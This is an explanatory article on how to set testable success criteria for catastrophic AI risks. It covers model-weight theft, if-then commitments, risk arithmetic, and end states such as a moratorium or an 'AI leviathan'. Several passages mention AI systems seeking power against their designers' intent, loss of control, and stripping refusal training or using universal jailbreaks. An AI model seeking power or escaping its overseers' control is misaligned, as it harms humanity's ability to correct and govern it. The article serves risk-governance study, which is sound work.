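# Setting success criteria for the mitigation of catastrophic AI risks

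## What a success criterion is

A success criterion for catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated condition that must hold for a given threat to count as successfully mitigated. Developers, governments and researchers have proposed many ways to lower these risks, such as tighter computer security and training models to refuse dangerous requests. A success criterion specifies what these measures must achieve, in terms that let someone other than its author check the result.

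The theft of a model's weights is a simple example. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls, where it can filter requests and close accounts. A thief with a copy can run the model elsewhere and, as Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

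### Threat models and catastrophic risk

A threat model describes who or what could cause a catastrophe, by which steps, and under which assumptions. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a safety framework the company has since replaced, a threat model combines actors, attack pathways, the model capabilities the attack depends on, and types of harm.

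In a weight theft scenario, a terrorist group with money but no trained biologist might break into a developer's network and copy the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon. The group would then strip out the refusal training, ask the model for advice at each stage, and release the weapon. Every step is open to dispute. The model may not be good enough, or the group may fail to get the materials. Karnofsky noted, for instance, that controls on DNA synthesis might stop even someone with expert advice from making the weapon.

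Definitions of catastrophic risk differ in how much harm they require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a much lower threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Bales uses the term for existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If a stolen model helped someone kill sixty people in a chemical attack, the harm would exceed California's threshold but fall far short of Bales's. The developer could therefore fail a criterion based on California's definition and still meet one based on Bales's.

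### Trigger, measure and criterion

Suppose a developer's policy contains these three sentences:

- Trigger: "When a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, we will strengthen our security."
- Measure: "We will require two employees to approve every access to the weights."
- Criterion: "Criminal and terrorist groups that try to steal the weights will probably fail."

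Unlike a measure or a trigger, a success criterion describes the state the developer is trying to reach, without mentioning any particular safeguard. A measure is an action or safeguard meant to lower the risk. A trigger is the capability or event at which a stronger measure becomes due. It sets when to act, but not what the action must achieve.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has a trigger, a criterion and measures. The trigger, which Anthropic called a Capability Threshold, was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The criterion was that the company be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its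 own employees (with exceptions), and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy set out measures separately, including an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of staff would work on security or something close to it. Anthropic's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) also has a list from October 2024 that consists only of measures. These planned controls include giving staff only temporary access to the weights, with a hardware key and a colleague's approval, restricting machines to approved software, and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

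Without the criterion, an outsider can check whether the developer kept its word but has no standard for deciding whether the weights are safe enough. An auditor might confirm that the model crossed the threshold in March and that two-person approval was working by April. If thieves then stole the weights through a tampered software update, the auditor could not say whether the policy had failed, because the developer did everything it promised and the policy names no result that the theft contradicts. A year without a theft would not show that the policy had worked either, since perhaps no capable group tried. Security is hard to judge by counting controls because, as Karnofsky observed, one weak link can dramatically worsen the whole, and a developer that installs nineteen controls out of twenty can still be easy to steal from.

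Adding the criterion gives the auditor something to test, by hiring a team with the skills and budget of an organised crime group and seeing whether it can steal the weights. The developer can also replace one control with a better one without rewriting the policy. For a similar reason, Anthropic's own policy has not listed required controls for future levels of capability since version 3.0, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. For the weapons threat, Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It separately lists what this "will likely require".

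A criterion that depends on the strength of an argument is harder to audit than one that depends on approvals, which an auditor can count. Anthropic also concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It recommends these criteria to the whole industry, and it expects to meet the one for this weapons threat but does not guarantee it.

Meeting a success criterion still leaves residual risk, the risk that remains once the measures are in place. In the weight-theft example, part of this risk comes from groups that "probably" fail but sometimes succeed. Another part comes from attackers the criterion never covered. Version 2.2 left out state programmes that target the company specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Whether the residual risk is acceptable depends on the risk tolerance, the highest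 level of risk that the responsible body accepts. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below those thresholds.

Marginal risk is the risk that one model or developer adds to what would exist without it. If anyone can download a model for free, the theft of an equally capable one adds little risk, even if total risk is high.

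### What a criterion assumes about the future

People who write threat models do not know what the coming decades will look like, and Bales describes two ways to handle this. They can assess how plausible a claim about the future is, or they can simply assume it. A threat model built on assumed claims is conditional, meaning that it gives the risk of catastrophe by some mechanism if the future unfolds as assumed.

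Bales's own model is of this kind. It concerns harms from AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, that make one another worse until they add up to a catastrophe. He assumes without argument that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will stay slow enough for humans to engage with it (at least with the help of AI tools), and that no AI agent will pursue its goals without limit, like the hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. He claims only that this future is plausible enough to prepare for, and adds that getting through it well might matter even if it were brief.

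A criterion drawn from a conditional threat model carries the same condition. Write $A$ for the assumptions and $C$ for a catastrophe by the route in question. Then

$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(C \mid \text{not } A)$$

and a criterion written under $A$ is designed to limit only $P(C \mid A)$. Take some invented numbers. If meeting the criterion keeps that probability at 1 in 1,000, and the assumptions have a 90 percent chance of being true, the first term comes to 0.0009. The second term could lie anywhere between zero and 0.1, and meeting the criterion does not by itself show where.

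Assumptions of this sort determined which attackers Anthropic's weight-theft criterion covered. The company excluded targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. In May 2025 it also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It reasoned that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people with an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's refusals) is more likely than theft to lead to this. After the change, an employee with standing access could have stolen the weights without the company failing its criterion. The company's reasoning holds if the thief shares the weights with few people, but a thief who posted them online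 would create the same mass access that the company associated with jailbreaks.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

Many of today's criteria grew out of if-then commitments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the underlying idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, set out the general form in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it delays deployment or further development if it needs time to put them in place. The commitments appealed partly because people could agree to them while disagreeing about when X would arrive. Those who expected X soon would get protections soon, while those who expected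 it late or never would be committing to little more than a programme of tests.

Karnofsky called capability X a tripwire. In his example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined actor would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights.

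Both of those conditions are success criteria, but an if-then commitment doesn't have to include one. Y can also be a list of controls, and the commitment then has a trigger and measures but no success criterion. According to Karnofsky, Google DeepMind's framework at the time was even looser, because it paired capability levels with a range of mitigation options and let the company decide case by case which option suited which level.

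A second paper by Karnofsky, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), covers only the "if" half. He noted that companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. He proposed that a tripwire should rest on a plausible threat model and concern a capability that might emerge relatively soon. The mitigations should be hard enough to need preparing in advance. The potential damage should be very high, which he put at a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. The description should be concrete enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests of the capability that anyone could run in practice. For a weapons capability, such a test might have the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

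Experience since then has been mixed. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it credited the if-then approach with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. It also reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Karnofsky had also warned in 2024 that if-then commitments may be poorly suited to diffuse risks, which accumulate from many acts that are each tolerable on their own.

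### Who writes success criteria

Developers write most success criteria. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies define capability thresholds, eleven include security for model weights, and all twelve include safeguards on deployment. Most standards for those safeguards are stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark before deployment. A numerical standard is easier to check, but this one measures a model's answers to a set of questions and provides little direct evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

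Legislators and regulators have so far mainly required developers to document risk thresholds that the developers choose themselves. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer in California must publish and follow a framework that includes how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

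Much of the vocabulary that companies use for success criteria comes from researchers. Companies use security levels from RAND, a research organisation, to state which kinds of attacker their model weights should be protected against. When Anthropic revised its testing in 2024, it drew on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

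Setting a criterion is one step in a longer task. Planners first choose an end state, the lasting condition of the world that the strategy aims to reach. They then write a testable criterion for one threat and work backwards to the measures that would satisfy it. Finally, they judge whether the criterion is met, and they revise it when the threat model changes.

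## Choosing the end state for the whole problem

A plan for managing AI risk can start from a list of catastrophes to prevent or from the lasting state it should bring about. AI governance has often worked from a list, with separate efforts against weapons misuse, loss of control and other threats. The research group Convergence Analysis argues for starting with the end state, and proposes existential security, meaning that AI poses only a negligible existential risk. This condition must last forever, or at least until people have had time to decide carefully what future they want.

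One argument for choosing an end state for the whole problem is that a single outcome is easier to plan for than many. Similarly, new chess players often find it easier to learn an opening system, a standard arrangement of their own pieces, than to learn how to avoid each opening trap. The other argument is that measures against one threat can undermine measures against another. For example, tight security around model weights keeps out terrorists, but it also hides a project from rival governments, and some proposals for restraining AI development depend on those governments being able to watch each other's progress.

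Choosing an end state still requires the list of catastrophes, because a state is secure only if it rules out all of them, along with any that nobody has thought of yet. People also agree more readily about failure than about success. Almost everyone wants to stop a terrorist from making a biological weapon, but any description of a good long-term future implies something about who should hold power and what is good for people. To try to limit this disagreement, Convergence Analysis describes an end state in which humanity is free to flourish, but doesn't specify what flourishing is.

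Even a modest end state has several parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes existential catastrophe in terms of biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. A small population could survive but lose the other two. Whether a loss is permanent depends on what people can still restore, which a description of the world at one moment can't show. An end state therefore has to include some means of correcting mistakes.

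### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis uses the military term "theory of victory" for an end state combined with a strategy for reaching it. It sets two criteria for the end state. First, existential risk must fall to a negligible level and stay there, or keep falling, for a very long time. Second, humanity must keep its options open so that it doesn't get stuck in a future that is safe but bad or mediocre.

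The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out a plan to persuade every major AI company to stop work immediately and voluntarily. It also has to specify what people should do. Hobbhahn and colleagues' earlier list of six good outcomes includes one in which alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) turns out to be much easier than expected. Reviewing the list, Convergence Analysis called this outcome more of a hope than a plan.

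Finally, the theory should work in all plausible scenarios, whether advanced AI arrives early or late and whether alignment is easy or hard. A single plan is unlikely to do this, so the group expects a good theory to consist of conditional plans, with different end states and strategies for different scenarios.

The world can avoid a catastrophe for decades without being secure against it, as the case of nuclear weapons shows. No country has used one in war since 1945, but Convergence Analysis argues that mutually assured destruction, the threat of devastating retaliation against any attacker, does not amount to existential security because it works only if nuclear powers behave rationally enough.

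### The arithmetic of lasting safety

Small risks add up over time. Write $r_t$ for the probability of an existential catastrophe in year $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of a catastrophe within $T$ years is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - r_t)$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 years is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. Over 500 years it exceeds 99 percent. With a smaller constant risk, the chance still approaches certainty, but more slowly.

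If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and falls steadily, halving every ten years, the total probability of catastrophe over all time is only about 14 percent, and roughly half of that comes in the first decade. If the risk instead stays level for ten years before each halving, the total is about 18 percent. In general, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum of the yearly risks over all future years is finite.

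Convergence Analysis uses this reasoning to reject continual risk management as a goal if the risk never becomes negligible. The arithmetic does rule out holding risk at a fixed, tolerated level forever. The promises companies made in Seoul have this weakness, since a developer could keep every model below its risk threshold while the total risk grew with each release. But continual management that keeps reducing the risk can limit the total. Convergence Analysis allows for something similar when it suggests that planners might first pursue an easier goal to gain time, then a sustainable one.

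Its own benchmark, an "expected time to failure" of several hundred or several thousand years, is also looser than the word "negligible" implies. If the risk is constant, an expected time of 1,000 years means a 0.1 percent chance of failure each year, or about 9.5 percent over a century, and 500 years means about 18 percent over a century.

Requiring risk to keep falling is also not enough, because risk can fall every year and still make catastrophe certain eventually. This would happen if the risk were 1 percent in the first year, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. But the total risk over the first million years would be only about 13 percent, so the eventual certainty hardly matters to anyone planning today. A planner could avoid both problems by requiring total risk to stay below a set limit over a fixed period, such as 1 percent over the next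 thousand years.

All of this applies to what *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world remains vulnerable to a threat such as an asteroid strike. The paper contrasts it with step risk, a spike of danger around a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human expert at almost every cognitive task). Waiting can reduce a step risk by giving researchers more time to prepare, but state risks keep accumulating in the meantime.

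Suppose, using invented numbers, that those other risks come to 0.1 percent a year and that the first superintelligence would carry a 10 percent risk if built today. A fifty-year delay would add almost 5 percent of other risk, so it would lower the total only if it brought the risk from superintelligence below about 5.4 percent.

### Three candidate end states

Convergence Analysis examines three theories of victory without choosing between them. The first is a moratorium, in which countries agree to indefinitely prevent AI development beyond some threshold. While it holds, nobody builds the dangerous systems, but humanity can still use weaker AI and could lift the ban once robust safeguards exist.

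A moratorium would need unprecedented global coordination and tight control over computing power. Governments would have to forgo a technology that could bring wealth and military advantage. Nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent. Efforts to stop their spread have largely succeeded since the Cold War, with North Korea as an exception, but disarmament has been less successful.

A moratorium could also become harder to maintain. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns that better algorithms may let people do dangerous work on more and more of the world's existing hardware. The yearly chance of a breach could then rise, and the moratorium would fail the arithmetic test. The team also notes that new algorithmic ideas may instead become harder to find, especially for rogue groups with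 few resources.

The second candidate is an "AI leviathan", meaning a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer of such a system could impose this arrangement, or several countries could set it up together. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell similarly suggested that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm.

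An enforcer with a decisive advantage, or leviathan, would solve the moratorium's main problem, but only if its builders can control it. Convergence Analysis argues that a leviathan isn't worth building if the first advanced system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without one. This compares one plan's chance of failure with the other's chance of success. If the system had a 30 percent chance of pursuing bad goals and the moratorium had a 20 percent chance of success, the leviathan would not be worth building under this rule, even though it would work 70 percent of the time if nothing else went wrong. It makes more sense to compare the two plans' chances of failure and how bad each failure would be. A failed moratorium puts the world back in a race, while a failed leviathan may already be too powerful for anyone to stop.

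Even an obedient leviathan might lock in its builders' mistakes. Samuel Hammond argues for a "bounded leviathan" that stays under human control. Convergence Analysis points out that human control could weaken the leviathan's enforcement and would give malicious people something to capture. The proposal also leaves open who should build the system and how it would represent humanity's collective interests.

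The third candidate is defensive acceleration, in which governments and technologists promote defensive uses of AI so that they permanently outpace offensive ones. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, introduced the term. Governments could fund research in cybersecurity and biosecurity, reward companies that pursue it, and ban some offensive technologies. Few technologies would be banned forever, since most could be allowed once defences were ready.

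But private companies pursue profit, and people can't always predict whether a technology will favour attack or defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic because some technologies, including biological weapons, appear much easier to use than to defend against. Convergence Analysis suspects that defensive acceleration would work better alongside another theory, such as a moratorium, than alone.

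People who can't agree on a theory of victory can still cooperate. Convergence Analysis suggests favouring measures that support several theories at once, such as raising public awareness and building up the organisations that govern AI. If few such measures exist, it may be better to commit to one theory or a small group of compatible ones.

### Carlsmith's definitions of success

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, sets a lower bar than existential security. To define what it would mean to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence, he starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a scenario where AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. A voluntary handover of power doesn't count as such a scenario. Benefits means gaining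 access to the main good things superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases.

A world that misses Safety has failed. Safety without Benefits is a "costly non-failure", and Carlsmith thinks people should accept it if necessary. Achieving both is "victory". He also distinguishes three ways not to fail:

- Avoiding: nobody builds superintelligent agents.
- Handling: people build them and keep control, but can't safely draw on their main useful abilities. They might be able to use them only for mathematical research, for instance.
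- Solving: people build them, keep control, gain the main benefits, and can safely draw on the agents' main useful abilities.

Solving the problem always counts as victory. Avoiding or handling it may also count if people can get the benefits another way, such as from narrower AI systems or enhanced human thinking. The benefits condition requires only that some humans could obtain the benefits, whether or not they choose to. A totalitarian regime that used superintelligence for bad ends could therefore meet Carlsmith's definition of victory, while failing Convergence Analysis's requirement to keep humanity's options open.

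Carlsmith decides against several stricter standards. One of these, "safety at all scales", would require people to be able to move safely from the first superintelligences to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. He sees no point in planning for all of that now, because the first safe superintelligences could help with it. If they tried their hardest and failed, unaided humans would have failed too. Carlsmith accepts that this argument depends on the systems actually trying their hardest, and he assumes they would want to help keep their successors safe.

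"Fully competitive safety" would require safety measures that hold a careful developer back so little that it could keep pace with extremely reckless ones. Carlsmith asks only that the disadvantage be small enough to prevent a loss of control, given the competition that exists. He argues that most developers have reason to fear that outcome, and that careful ones can share evidence and safety techniques with the rest. If some developers ignore the evidence, however, how much of a disadvantage the careful ones can accept depends on how far ahead they are.

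"Permanent safety" would require perpetual security against loss of control. Carlsmith thinks seeking this means trying to control the future too much, and that people today should help their successors without trying to "solve the whole future". Cumulative risk doesn't rule out his approach, because later generations could reach lasting security that nobody designed in advance if superintelligent help makes the yearly risk fall fast enough. But his definition doesn't require the risk to fall, so a world could meet it and still face a 1 percent risk every year.

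He also doesn't require "near-term safety", which means avoiding a loss of control for roughly the first few decades after superintelligence arrives. A developer could meet his definition of solving the problem even if a rogue AI were already loose elsewhere or reckless rivals held most of the power. He leaves this standard out partly to focus on the technical problem, and partly because some ways of stabilising the world rely on a frightening amount of top-down control.

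These are good reasons to define alignment narrowly, but the definition is too weak to be the end state of a whole strategy, because a developer could meet it shortly before a catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that other conditions are needed. He calls safe superintelligent help an intermediate goal, valuable mainly because it could improve decisions about AI and help with other urgent risks.

### Ending the acute risk period

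Near-term safety is close to an older goal, ending the acute risk period, when AI could soon cause an existential catastrophe and people have to respond under time pressure. MIRI (2017) made this goal central when it explained its strategy to donors. It worked backward from good long-run outcomes, asking how each step was most likely to come about.

MIRI believed that anyone who rushed to lock in a long-run future would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in imagining it and in carrying it out, so it didn't try to describe the best one. In its view, someone would first have to end the acute risk period. Humanity would then need a stable period to gain the knowledge and judgement to choose a long-run future.

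MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with "minimal aligned AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. "Minimal" means the system could do only the few science and engineering tasks needed to end the danger, because MIRI expected every extra capability to make alignment harder. The project that built it would need strong security, trustworthy leadership, a deep understanding of how the system worked, and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met all its conditions.

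This sequence partly answers the objection about lock-in, because it postpones irreversible choices until the time pressure has gone. But the project that ended the acute period might itself cause lock-in. It would need the power to stop others from building dangerous AI, and it could use that power to impose its own idea of a good future.

One way to guard against this is to ask who would gain. In a demanding version of this test, a coalition large enough to carry out the strategy must find it a strong improvement on what would otherwise happen. That coalition is roughly a weighted majority of the people whose decisions shape AI. Each member judges by their own preferences, supposing they were as well informed as they realistically could be. The strategy must also avoid creating catastrophic risks that would leave the world worse off than it is now.

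This test doesn't require decision-makers to agree on the best long-run future, and a project that served only one country's leaders would probably fail it. But people outside the coalition, including most of the public, have no say. The test is also hard to apply because it depends on what leaders would want if they understood the situation better, which asking them now wouldn't settle.

An end state may also be out of reach. MIRI later reported that it no longer had enough hope in its main research to keep focusing on it, and spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans. It has since shifted towards policy and communications.

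### Where four scenarios lead

By 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team wanted to stop frontier AI development before it became dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI, and the team asks what a successful end state would be in each.

In the scenario it prefers, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and then use it to begin a "Halt". The Halt could start with an emergency response to an immediate threat, followed by a short pause of months or years and then a moratorium that might last decades. Safe uses of AI, such as narrow systems for medicine, would continue. The Halt is a way to buy time, and the team lists "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

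In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. The intended end state resembles the AI leviathan, with the United States in charge of an international regime. The team lists seven ways the project could fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, technical limits, misalignment, failure to turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and governance failures such as a power grab. Any one of them would defeat the project. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each, it would succeed less than half the time.

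Under "Light-Touch", companies continue much as they do now, with little government intervention. The team has seen no credible account of how this could remain stable, so this scenario doesn't identify a lasting end state. Under "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This works only if each can detect and disrupt a rival's project before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies, and that balance may be hard to maintain for decades.

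The team rates each scenario against four kinds of catastrophe:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements and follow mainly from its general descriptions of the scenarios. The low rating for war under a Halt is the most doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* that countries enforcing a moratorium must be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a violation more than a conflict between nations. A low risk of war is plausible if every major power joins willingly, but much less so if one refuses.

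Lock-in is rated medium because centralised control over computing power could help an authoritarian government. To address this, the team proposes a treaty that would bind all its members equally and that its members would enforce together.

The team also accepts that governments currently lack the political will for a Halt, so it mainly asks them to preserve the ability to stop by building the Off Switch. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could still support this, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

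If a Halt began, governments could lift it once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI development wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The team doesn't say how much confidence would be enough or who would decide. Two governments could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the condition had been met, and the one with the most to gain from resuming development would have a reason to say it had.

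## Writing a testable criterion for one threat

Governments that halted AI development until they had "justified confidence" in its safety could argue indefinitely about whether they had it. A criterion for a single threat avoids this only if it specifies in advance the harm and its severity, the actors it covers, the probability it allows, the time period, the baseline for comparison, how confident assessors must be, and who decides.

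### From a vague aim to a full criterion

Suppose a developer starts with the aim "prevent catastrophic misuse". That aim covers any catastrophic misuse of a model by anyone, so the developer first has to choose one threat. In this example, the threat is criminals who use AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

The criterion needs a threshold for catastrophic harm that excludes an attack that closes a hospital's booking system for an afternoon but could include a blackout across a whole country in winter. The developer can borrow the casualty and damage figures in California's Senate Bill 53. It also needs a rule about causation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, start from the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Because a general-purpose model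 contributes slightly to a vast number of events, they suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects. It would then include deaths from a cyberattack but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

"Criminals" is also too vague. The developer might limit the criterion to criminal and terrorist groups without state backing, on the grounds that major states can already carry out such attacks. The criterion should cover groups that steal the model as well as those that use the developer's products. Otherwise the developer could still meet its criterion after a group stole the weights and used them to black out a city.

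"Prevent" implies a probability of zero, which no developer can achieve while people use the model, so the developer has to name a probability it accepts, say 1 in 10,000. That figure means little without a time period, because 1 in 10,000 a year allows about ten times as much risk as 1 in 10,000 a decade. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period fits the yearly business cycle but leaves out slow projects, such as a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The developer can include these by counting the harm in the year attackers use the model, even if the damage comes later.

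Criminals attacked hospitals before AI could help them, so the developer also needs a baseline. If it compares its model with whatever else is available at the time, the baseline rises each time a competitor releases a dangerous model. It could use a fixed date instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

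Estimates of such small probabilities are very uncertain, so the criterion must state how sure the assessors have to be. Suppose their middle estimate of the added risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000. The middle estimate is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. But if the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average of the possible values is about 1 in 7,500, which exceeds the limit. The average is higher than the middle estimate because the high values lie much further above it than the low values lie below it. If the criterion required 95 percent confidence, the assessors would have to use the upper end of the range, 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit.

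Finally, somebody has to decide. A developer that judges its own estimates has a commercial reason to choose the most favourable reading, so in this example a regulator appoints outside assessors and rules on their findings. The full criterion might then read:

> Use of this model during any one year, through the developer's products or a stolen copy, adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the probability that criminal or terrorist groups without state backing will carry out a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure in that year or later. An attack is severe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The added probability is measured against a world with only the AI models available in 2023. Assessors appointed by the regulator must be 95 percent confident that the added risk is within this limit, and the regulator decides whether they have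 shown it.

Assessors can't check this criterion by waiting, because it would take about 30,000 years of use without such an attack to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000. They have to build a risk model instead, which estimates how many groups would try, how much the AI would help them, and how much damage they would do. Because the criterion's wording is fixed, two assessors who reach different conclusions can at least find which estimate they disagree on.

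### Four forms of criterion

The criterion above limits the risk that one model adds. Developers and regulators also use other forms, some of which are easier to test. For the same threat, they might look like this:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerical risk limit | The probability that criminals use AI to carry out such an attack is below 1 in 1,000 a year. |
| Limit on added risk | This model adds no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to that probability. |
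| Resistance to a class of attacker | Criminal groups with up to $1 million and no state backing can't get the model to help them with such an attack. |
| Required argument | The developer makes a strong argument that the model won't make such groups significantly more likely to succeed. |

Numerical limits are common in older industries. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

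Limits in these units don't cap the total risk. If airlines flew 10 million hours a year with a failure rate exactly at the aviation limit, the chance of such a failure would be about 1 percent a year. At 100 million hours, it would be nearly 10 percent.

Engineers can't directly observe a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour, but they can measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If three independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion. This calculation is much less reliable when an intelligent attacker causes the failures. Someone who finds a way past one of a developer's filters may have found a way past the others too, so assessors can't simply multiply the failure rates.

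A limit on added risk suits experiments because researchers can give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare how well they do. A trial with a few hundred people might show that the model raises success at a practice task from 10 to 30 percent, but it could not detect a change of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a real attack. To calculate that change from the trial's result, assessors still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and what else might stop them.

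Hired teams can test resistance to a class of attacker more directly, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence. If ten teams all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The test also doesn't measure how many real groups would try, how much harm they would do, or what a stronger attacker could achieve.

The choice of attacker can also depend on politics. For its more advanced capability thresholds, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with Security Level 4, the second highest of RAND's five levels, but it would adjust this to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If a powerful state joined such a regime, developers in other member states would no longer have to treat it as a threat to their model weights, and the criterion would become easier to meet without any improvement in security.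 A tester would therefore need to know which governments' promises are credible.

### Why Anthropic asks for a strong argument

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used AI Safety Levels, sets of required controls that became stricter as models became more capable. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.4 still uses safety levels to describe the protections on existing models. For future capabilities, it specifies what a developer should argue and which actors the argument should address.

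Anthropic says it made this change because AI is developing so quickly that the company can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Unlike a fixed list, an argument can take account of evidence and defences that didn't exist when the company wrote the policy.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. It claims that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Numbering the claims lets a critic challenge a particular step, but the wording is imprecise. If "very unlikely" means 2 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 0.8 percent. If "very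 unlikely" means 10 percent instead, the chance is 4 percent. Only the first estimate would meet a limit of 1 percent, but both might meet a criterion that required a strong argument.

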